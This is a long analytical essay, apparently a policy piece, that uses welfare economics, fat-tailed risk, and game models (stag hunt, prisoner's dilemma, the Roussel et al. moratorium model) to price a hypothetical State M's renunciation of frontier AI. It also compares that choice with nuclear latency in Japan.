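The answer depends on γ, the Ramsey rule's measure of how fast extra money loses value. If γ is 0, utility is linear, so an extra dollar is always worth the same. State M should then want a guaranteed 999% rise in consumption, because average consumption is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 10.99 times today's level. If γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling is equally valuable, and State M should want a guaranteed rise of only 7.2%.

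If γ is 2, utility is −1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is −1 today and stays below 0 however rich the country becomes. The gamble's expected utility is −0.99 − 0.00001, the same as that of a guaranteed rise in consumption of about 1%. Even an infinite prize would be worth only about 1%, because it would raise expected utility by just 0.00001 more. For a state that consumes $1 trillion a year, the three answers are about $10 trillion, $72 billion and $10 billion a year.

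The same reasoning applies to prizes with no finite average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption is multiplied by a random number from a Pareto distribution with k equal to 1 and a minimum of 1, which has an infinite average. A guaranteed 1% rise in consumption is equally good if utility is logarithmic, and a 0.5% rise is enough if utility is −1/c. One could still construct a tail fat enough to make the required rise infinite under logarithmic utility, but not under −1/c, because that utility has an upper limit.

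These figures also exaggerate what State M would lose by renouncing, because it could still buy access. If explosive growth made owners of frontier AI a thousand times richer and buyers only five hundred times richer, then with utility of −1/c, a 1% chance of the extra wealth from owning would be worth about 0.001% of consumption, or $10 million a year, even though the extra wealth itself would be enormous. The chance of vast riches would then account for very little of the price of renunciation.

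*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) considers a γ of 2 plausible, based on many empirical studies. But those studies compare ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed people a thousand times richer than Americans.

### The dismal theorem

Values of γ that make vast gains matter less also make vast losses matter more. Weitzman, studying climate change, asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in a future that might include a catastrophe.

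If consumption growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, disasters are rare enough that the amount people should give up is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a distribution that looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. As the possible disaster gets worse, its probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises, so the amount people should give up becomes infinite. More data doesn't change this, because any finite record contains too few disasters to show how likely the worst ones are. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*.

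He made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies. With γ at 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if people value survival at a hundred times their yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at a thousand times. The answer depends heavily on this minimum, which nobody can measure.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail causes this trouble only if it is fat enough, given the degree of risk aversion. In his simplified version, γ must exceed k + 1. He estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower estimate, γ would have to exceed 3.4. Falls of more than half were quite common, at 1.1% of his country-year observations, but the very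 worst falls were too rare to produce an infinite answer.

Nordhaus's data can't rule out a new kind of disaster. None of the countries in his data lost a conflict to a rival with superhuman AI, and Nordhaus himself lists "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews another reply, made by Horowitz and Lange and by Karp. They argue that even if the first guaranteed unit has infinite value, people shouldn't give up everything, because further units are worth much less once a reasonable amount has been set aside for the catastrophe. Millner objects that this assumes what is set aside can reliably reach people during the catastrophe, which he doubts for climate change. A renouncing state has the same problem, because a payment helps in the worst outcome only if the state still has the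 money then.

### When no payment is enough

Suppose that renouncing adds a 1% chance that a country with frontier AI dominates State M and cuts its consumption to a thousandth of today's level. State M's utility is −1/c, where c is its consumption as a multiple of today's level. Without the deal, its welfare is −1. With the deal, the chance of domination contributes 0.01 × −1,000, or −10. In the other 99% of cases, a payment cannot raise utility above 0, so welfare stays below −10 however large the payment is. A payment that State M enjoys only if it avoids domination therefore cannot compensate it.

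| Utility | Guaranteed rise worth as much as a 1% chance of a thousandfold gain | Rise in the good outcome that makes up for a 1% chance of falling to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 999% | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| −1/c (γ = 2) | 1.0% | No rise is enough |

With γ at 2, the risk of domination makes the right to build impossible to price, while the possibility of vast riches adds almost nothing to its value. A government that doubts this can look for a lower γ, but it then has to give the possibility of vast riches more weight.

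The payer can solve the problem by limiting the damage. If State M were sure of keeping some minimum share of today's consumption even under domination, these are the payments it would need in the good outcome:

| Consumption State M is sure to keep | Extra consumption needed in the good outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% ($10 billion a year) |
| 10% | 10% ($100 billion a year) |
| 2% | 98% ($980 billion a year) |
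| 1% or less | No amount is enough |

A defence guarantee that raised the minimum from 2% to 10% would be worth far more to State M than an extra $500 billion a year in cash. So would emergency food and energy supplies that an enemy's AI couldn't disable, if they had the same effect. Making domination less likely can also make a finite payment enough. Even if domination would cut State M's consumption to a thousandth of today's level, doubling its consumption would compensate it if renouncing added only a 0.05% chance of that outcome.

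A poor chance of reaching the frontier also lowers the price, though less than one might expect. Suppose State M faces a 1% chance of domination unless it has frontier AI, and any attempt to build it has a 5% chance of success. Renouncing then adds only 0.05 percentage points to the risk. Even if the attempt were free, State M would still want a payment that doubled its consumption in the good outcome. When only money counted, a 5% chance of success made the right to build worthless.

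All this assumes that other countries keep building frontier AI. If the treaty also stopped them, renouncing might add no risk of domination.

### If AI itself is dangerous

Frontier AI could also kill the people it was supposed to enrich, and this risk lowers the value of the right to build it. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), examines how much of the risk is worth accepting. In its simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start in either case.

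Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With γ at 2, a year of life at today's American living standards has a utility of 6, where being dead has a utility of 0. Infinite consumption raises that only to 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of the same gain, and after discounting, the gain from growth is worth half the gain from the singularity. People should therefore refuse the singularity if it carries more than a 7.1% risk of extinction. With γ at 3, the limit is 2.6%.

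In this model, a 3% risk would reduce the value of being able to trigger a singularity by 42%. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the highest acceptable risk is much higher, about 30% with γ at 2, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra dollars do. But State M could get many of the same medicines without owning the AI that discovered them.

State M should lower its price only for the danger its own programme creates. If three other countries keep building the same systems, State M's restraint may hardly change its citizens' chance of survival. But even a small reduction in risk is valuable. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, using the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to a life. If renouncing lowered the risk to each of State M's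 25 million people by 0.01 percentage points, that would be worth $25 billion at the American rate, and State M could sell its $68 billion option for $43 billion. State M would probably value a life at less than the United States does, so the discount would be smaller.

AI's harms may arrive before its large economic gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits but may hasten the risks, because an attacker needs to damage only one of them. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm in a financial system or a virology laboratory long before the economy grew at 30% a year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that gradual adoption can be best when a technology's harms are uncertain. A state that believes this should ask for a smaller payment to sign a temporary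 ban, since it would want to wait anyway.

### A share instead of a sum

A government that still thinks in terms of linear utility might refuse any fixed payment. The leading state could instead offer it a share of the eventual gains, which avoids having to estimate them. If the leading state will gain ten times as much from frontier AI as State M would have gained by owning it, a tenth of the leading state's gains would equal what State M gave up.

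| State M's gain from ownership | What the right to build would have brought, after costs | Fixed payment | A tenth of the leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0 | $68 billion | $20 billion |
| $400 billion | $340 billion | $68 billion | $400 billion |
| $40 trillion | $39.94 trillion | $68 billion | $40 trillion |

The share is always worth at least as much as the right to build, even if the gains have an infinite average. Neither side has to know k. The leader also pays less when AI produces smaller gains than expected, and State M gets the most help when foreign AI has transformed its economy the most.

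A much smaller share might be enough. If State M has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the frontier, a hundredth of the leader's gain equals its expected gain. Risk aversion lowers the figure further. With logarithmic utility, a one-in-ten chance of becoming a thousand times richer is worth roughly as much as a guaranteed doubling, and doubling State M's consumption would require about a thousandth of the prize.

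The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a gain from AI. Company shares or a fraction of tax revenue would be easier to audit than growth in national welfare, but a leading country could move profits elsewhere or give its own citizens the benefits as free services. A share also would not protect State M from domination, because a country powerful enough to dominate it could stop paying.

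### Do governments value risk this way?

In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when protection is ruinously expensive. If a country's utility were −1/c, where c is consumption, it would give up half its consumption forever to remove a 0.1% chance of falling to a thousandth of today's level. No government has come close to doing this. Nordhaus makes a similar objection using a killer asteroid. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid, however unlikely it is to hit.

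Of the replies to Weitzman, Millner thinks only this criticism of the utility function holds up. A different utility function can give finite answers even with fat tails. But he shows that even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, a society that adds their preferences together may still treat catastrophe as infinitely bad, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. So the criticism doesn't imply that a government should ask its citizens what they would pay and take the average.

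Actual spending on reducing AI's dangers suggests that governments value avoiding catastrophe much less than the formulas imply. Jones's model typically justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, which is more than $310 billion for the United States. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Governments can spend heavily on a danger once it is visible. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, the formula would have justified giving up more than 30% of GDP. If State M's government feared a 1% chance of domination as much as a 1% chance of death, and priced that risk at the American pandemic rate, it would want about $133 billion to accept it. That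 is nearly twice the $68 billion its right to build was worth in money, but a rich payer could afford it.

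## Does the price fall if rivals renounce too?

The risk of domination that can make State M's price so high comes from other countries' AI. If those countries also renounced frontier AI, State M would have less to fear and might accept a lower price. But it would also gain more by building frontier AI, because it would have the technology to itself, and that would raise its price.

The second effect can be the larger one. In the example with State N, State M's right to build was worth only about $2 billion when it expected State N to build regardless. If State N renounces permanently, State M no longer has to hurry, and the right is worth the full $68 billion. (All State M figures are still illustrative.)

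That example left out any harm State M would suffer if State N alone had frontier AI. If the expected harm is H, State M needs $2 billion plus H to renounce while State N builds, and $68 billion once State N has renounced. State N's renunciation therefore lowers the price only if H is more than $66 billion.

A payer can avoid the $68 billion price by making each state's promise conditional on the other's. If State N will build unless State M signs, then refusing puts State M back in the race, where its right to build is worth $2 billion. But if State M is one of fifty states asked to sign, it won't believe that the others would start building just because it stayed out.

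### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used two standard games to explain why states may arm against each other even when all of them would be safer if none did. In a *stag hunt*, hunters who work together catch a stag, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. These illustrative payoffs turn both games into a choice about AI:

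| What the two states do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | Racer 3, other 0 | Racer 5, other 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A state will restrain without payment if p is at least 2/3, so it needs assurance about its rival.

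In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival restrains with probability p, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from restraining. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. It needs a reward of at least 1 for restraining, or an equal penalty for racing.

| Chance that the rival restrains | Price of restraint in the stag hunt | Price of restraint in the prisoner's dilemma |
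|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The price falls in both games as the rival becomes more trustworthy, but it reaches zero only in the stag hunt. If inspections raised p from 1/3 to 2/3, they would save the payer one unit in the stag hunt and a third of a unit in the prisoner's dilemma.

Jervis also recommended making it less painful to be the only state that shows restraint. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for that outcome from 0 to 1 would lower the required p to 1/2. He thought cooperation was hardest when attack had the advantage over defence and when offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. Frontier AI may well make offence and defence hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws can help its owner fix them or exploit them.

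Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models them as costing 1 unit to build and letting a state that gets them first take 2 units from its rival. A state that builds alone gains 1, but if both build, each loses 1. Babic and Wong (2026) think AI competition is closer to a stag hunt, because the United States and China would both gain from trade and from preventing mistakes, such as overestimating each other's threat and escalating.

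### Getting richer or getting ahead

These payoffs assume that a state cares only about its own result, or its *absolute gains*. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also care about *relative gains*, or how much they gain compared with others, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy later.

The stag hunt can include this concern if each state subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4k to each state, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets nothing. Once k exceeds 0.25, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

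| k | Value of mutual restraint | Value of racing alone | What a state needs before it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 67% confidence in its rival |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 | 78% confidence |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3 | 92% confidence |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Certainty and a payment of 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Certainty and a payment of 3 |

The payments in the table come from a third country. A smaller payment would be enough if it came from the rival, because paying would also make the rival poorer, but for the same reason the rival would be more reluctant to pay.

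According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers describe AI competition as zero-sum, which corresponds to a k of 1. Mutual restraint is then worth nothing, because each state's gain cancels out the other's.

Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), argued that a state worries about its rival's gains when the rival could use them to attack it successfully, and worries less when war would be too destructive for either side. James Fearon, in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that war between nuclear powers would remain too destructive even with AGI. He doubts that AGI could reliably destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right,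 the United States and China have less reason to care about relative gains than their rhetoric implies, though a State M without nuclear weapons would have more reason to care than they do.

Duncan Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. For example, suppose State M plays the stag hunt separately with every other state and subtracts k times their average payoff from its own. Cheating one partner lowers State M's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 4, but the partner's loss is averaged over all the other states. State M therefore does better by cheating only if k is above 0.25 with two states in total, 0.5 with three, and 1 with five.

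Frontier AI may not fit this pattern, though. If one racer can get ahead of everyone at once, all the other states fall from 4 to 0, and the threshold stays at 0.25 however many states there are. Having more states also means having more potential racers.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The paper is a preprint, posted in May, and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

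The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. A logistic contest function converts the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, into its chance of winning when both states make the same choice:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight advantage almost guarantees victory, but as it grows, the odds move closer to even.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. If control of the superintelligence fails, both states lose C, so C is the harm of the catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win.

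Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a winner that paused has none. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1 and the two states are evenly matched, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

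Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state will pause if its rival pauses, provided that

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races, provided that

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Roussel and colleagues use these conditions to define four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C:

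| Δ | Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

For evenly matched states, a moratorium can benefit both sides once losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold is higher for a laggard because it gains more by racing against a paused leader. When the leader's chance of winning is 88%, the leader will always match the laggard's pause, but the laggard will race unless C is at least 3.6.

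A moratorium is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller or uncertainty is greater. If W falls to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain one when C is at least 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 while W stays at 1 also lowers the minimum C to 0.8. But if racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the minimum C rises to 2.9.

Governments disagree about C, and economic theory allows a wide range of values. Jones's 7.1% limit on acceptable extinction risk, for example, implies that extinction is about thirteen times as bad as a singularity is good. On that valuation, each state would pause whatever the other did.

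The same formulas show how large a payment a state would need in order to pause. For evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the payments are these shares of the value of a safe win:

| C | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 24% |
| 1 | 7% | 22% |
| 4 | Nothing | 13% |
| 9 | Nothing | Nothing |

A rival's restraint reduces the payment most when AI is moderately dangerous. If AI is harmless, each state still wants it even if the other renounces, and if AI is dangerous enough, each would renounce without being paid.

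In the model, a state seems to give up less by joining a moratorium than by renouncing, because the "pause" removes only the danger. One of the states still wins the prize, and neither loses anything from the delay. Under a permanent ban, neither state would get the prize. Let Q be what each state gets in a world without superintelligence. A state that broke the ban alone would be certain to win, so its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C. It prefers the ban only if C is at least (0.85 − Q)/0.15, which is 2.3 if Q is 0.5 and 4.3 if Q is 0.2.

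Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins. A chance that nobody could build superintelligence would reduce the gains and the dangers in the same proportion, leaving the thresholds unchanged.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than critics assume. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed later in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But none of this evidence measures the danger against the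 prize, as C does.

They list several simplifications in the model. It has one round, although states would probably pause at first and race later, once further caution added little safety. It treats each country as a single actor, but American presidents face an election every four years. It also stops when one state succeeds, although the loser might still build its own system and create a second risk of disaster. They expect more states to make a moratorium harder to sustain, the opposite of Snidal's result.

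They also suspect that states would pause more readily if they were unsure who was ahead. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND volume that includes Fearon's chapter, thinks the main danger is that this ambiguity will last a long time, because it invites miscalculation. Both could be right, since a government that doesn't know its position may hesitate to race and still misread its rival in a crisis.

### Why analysts disagree about the game

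In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Secrecy wouldn't help much, because such a large project would be hard to hide. The rival may also be able to steal the model, which would erase the lead. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

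A technology that could defeat a superpower's army would also be disastrous if its owner lost control of it. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a victorious United States might not remain a democracy.

They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their example, the payoff is 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state if the chance that its rival will also restrain is above about 11%. The game would become a prisoner's dilemma only if k exceeded 0.8.

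Another example in the same paper is less encouraging. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

The argument applies to superintelligence that arrives suddenly. Katzke and Futerman accept that the gains from AGI might spread gradually through economies, in which case other states could keep up and no state would gain a decisive military advantage. So a state that wants frontier AI mainly for growth will find their warnings less persuasive.

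RAND has published two analyses that start from a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but that in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also considers what states earn on the way to AGI, what they believe about the costs and when they expect to reach it.

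Others think the race is worth winning. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". It quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The American Enterprise Institute objects to a one-sided moratorium because China would continue, and notes that Alibaba's chief executive plans to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence.

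Some supporters of racing may agree with Katzke and Futerman about the payoffs but trust China less. Even in a stag hunt, a state should race if it puts p below the threshold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. They also doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres unless the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast.

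In other cases the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, how large the winner's lead would be, and whether anyone could detect cheating. A fairly small change in these beliefs can change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone has a payoff of 5. If it carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves the racer with nothing, its expected payoff falls to 4, the same as mutual restraint. If the disaster has a payoff of −10 instead, a chance of about 7% lowers the expected payoff to 4.

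Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That can be true in a stag hunt, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is rational only with a payment or a penalty.

### A deal that keeps China second

If the United States and China slow down together, the country that is behind stays behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, then offer to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down.

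For example, suppose a deal that freezes the ranking gives the leader a payoff of 5 and the laggard 1, while a race gives each of them 2. The laggard will refuse the deal unless somebody pays it at least 1 or throttling cuts its payoff from racing to 1 or less. If the laggard also subtracts half the leader's payoff from its own, the deal is worse for it than racing by 2.5 instead of 1.

Paying and threatening have the same effect on that calculation, but only paying leaves the laggard as well off as before. If China signed because the alternative had become worse, we could infer little from its signature about what it had lost. China could also retaliate. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, effective Chinese retaliation made Trump back down from his trade war in 2025.

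Chip controls are the obvious means of throttling. In November 2026, GZERO reports, Washington issued a rule aimed at overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it now requires licences for chip exports to five more countries. Relaxing such controls as part of a deal would give China hardware it could use to cheat, but refusing to relax them afterwards would remove its reason to sign.

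Beijing's reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown supports the claim that China won't accept second place. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology research, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

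A treaty could instead hold everyone to the same limit on training, as the 2025 draft would for Chinese and American developers. But the draft also lets states continue running existing models, so the United States would keep its stronger ones. It would have to share or retire them to give China equal standing.

Goldstein and Salib had earlier proposed that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, so that neither would come second. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they treated China's progress as a reason to collaborate. State M has little chance of leading, so it would lose less than China if the ranking were frozen.

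### Stopping alone

A leader that stops alone may keep its lead for longer than Sacks's remark suggests, because its rivals learn from its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be thirteen to fourteen months behind American ones, about twice the present gap, if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work so closely.

How a slowdown would affect the United States' lead over China depends on what is slowed. If American companies only held finished models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or widen. The United States would lose part of its lead if it limited computing power or the use of AI in research, though ChinaTalk doesn't expect it to lose all of it. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also argues that people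 who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities.

This reduces what the leader loses by slowing down temporarily on its own. It reduces the loss from permanent renunciation much less, because even a slow follower eventually overtakes a leader that has stopped.

State M is worse off if it stops alone. The leaders would continue at the same speed, so State M would lose its own chance at frontier AI without making anyone much safer. Its price would therefore be as high as if nobody had proposed a treaty, and the payer would get little for its money.

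### Catching a cheat

States give up less by renouncing together if each can see what the other is doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races in secret gets 5, but only 2 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing too. If the chance of detection is d, the expected payoff from cheating is 5 − 3d, which is less than the 4 from mutual renunciation when d exceeds 1/3.

| Chance of detection in time | Value of cheating | Payment needed, if the rival is sure to restrain |
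|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 33% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 0 |

Detection also protects the state that restrains. If the chance of detection is 50% for both sides, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt in which each state needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will restrain before it does the same.

The rival must find out early enough to catch up. Finke's four-month notice period allows time to build a data centre, but a state that has lost its researchers would need longer. The 2025 draft's limit on undeclared chips would help, because it applies to the preparations.

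Experts disagree about whether inspectors could verify that rivals have renounced frontier AI. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because military and civilian systems are often identical, and inspectors would therefore need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, and that capability tests are often inaccurate.

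Vaynman and Volpe's objection is stronger for a treaty on frontier AI than for one on superintelligence alone. Companies train frontier models to sell to ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to police a large commercial industry. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That could make an arms race easier to monitor, but it wouldn't verify a promise to stop building frontier models altogether.

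A serious AI accident could make governments more willing to renounce frontier AI but also make inspections harder. Schaefer thinks a major security incident might change China's policy on releasing open models. But based on Beijing's behaviour during Covid-19, she expects it to shut outsiders out rather than share what happened.

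## How much of the option does a state keep after renouncing?

The $68 billion price for permanent renunciation assumes that State M could never build frontier AI afterwards. But it would still have chips, engineers and know-how, and it might leave the treaty or break it. State M therefore keeps part of the option through its *latent capability*, which is whatever would let it resume frontier development.

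Suppose State M could restart for $90 billion, with a 0.6 chance of success. (All State M figures are illustrative.) Restarting costs more than the original $60 billion because State M would have to rebuild its team and replace old chips. It would restart only if frontier AI proved decisive, so it keeps an option worth 0.2 × (0.6 × 400 − 90), or $30 billion. Renouncing therefore gives up $38 billion of its original $68 billion option, and State M should accept no less than that in return.

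### Japan's unbuilt bomb

Japan has been in a similar position for about fifty years. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 but can extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. *Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard, 2022) reports that analysts have often estimated Japan would need six months to a year to build its first nuclear device.

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) distinguishes between nuclear latency and nuclear hedging. A country has *nuclear latency* when other programmes, such as nuclear power, have given it the ability to make weapons as a by-product and it does not plan to use that ability. A country practises *nuclear hedging* when it deliberately develops the ability but holds back from building a weapon. By Levite and Dalton's definition, a hedging state reaches the nuclear threshold when it could have a device within roughly three to six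 months of deciding to build one.

In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite called Japan the most salient example of nuclear hedging so far. Supporters of this view point to a 1969 Japanese foreign ministry study that recommended keeping the capability to make nuclear weapons. The historian Akira Kurosaki thinks bureaucratic inertia partly explains why Japan kept it. Japan's intentions matter to anyone deciding whether to trust it, but its plutonium would be just as useful for a bomb whatever those intentions were.

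### How an unbuilt weapon can deter

Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways in which a country without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them:

- **Proliferation:** it threatens to build a bomb if another country harms its interests.
- **Delayed attack:** it threatens to build a bomb after an attack and then use it in retaliation.
- **Doubt:** it is so close to a bomb that an attacker can't be sure it doesn't have one.

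Fuhrmann thinks threats to build nuclear weapons are likely to work only if the country is known to have facilities for enriching uranium or separating plutonium and the stakes are high enough to make the threat believable. The country must also show restraint, because a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects the country to build a bomb anyway.

In a talk about his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann said his team had found about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He compared how pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. When one rival gained these facilities but showed restraint, the pair's foreign policies became 8–12% more similar, but they became 10–32% less similar when it was racing for a bomb. He also found that restrained countries had fewer international crises.

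But United Nations votes measure deterrence indirectly, and a country may race for a bomb because relations with its rival are already getting worse. Fuhrmann's statistical methods reduce this problem but can't remove it. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, whom he quotes, concluded that latency by itself brings few security benefits.

Experts also disagree about how close to a bomb a country should get. Tristan Volpe (Carnegie Endowment, 2017) found a "sweet spot" for bargaining at the point where a country can produce the material for a bomb. He argues that a country that gets closer struggles to reassure others. Fuhrmann, in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), thinks being closer helps, provided the country can convince others that it isn't racing to build a bomb. He warned that some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was racing.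 The United States and Israel have since fought a war with Iran, which fits his warning about restraint.

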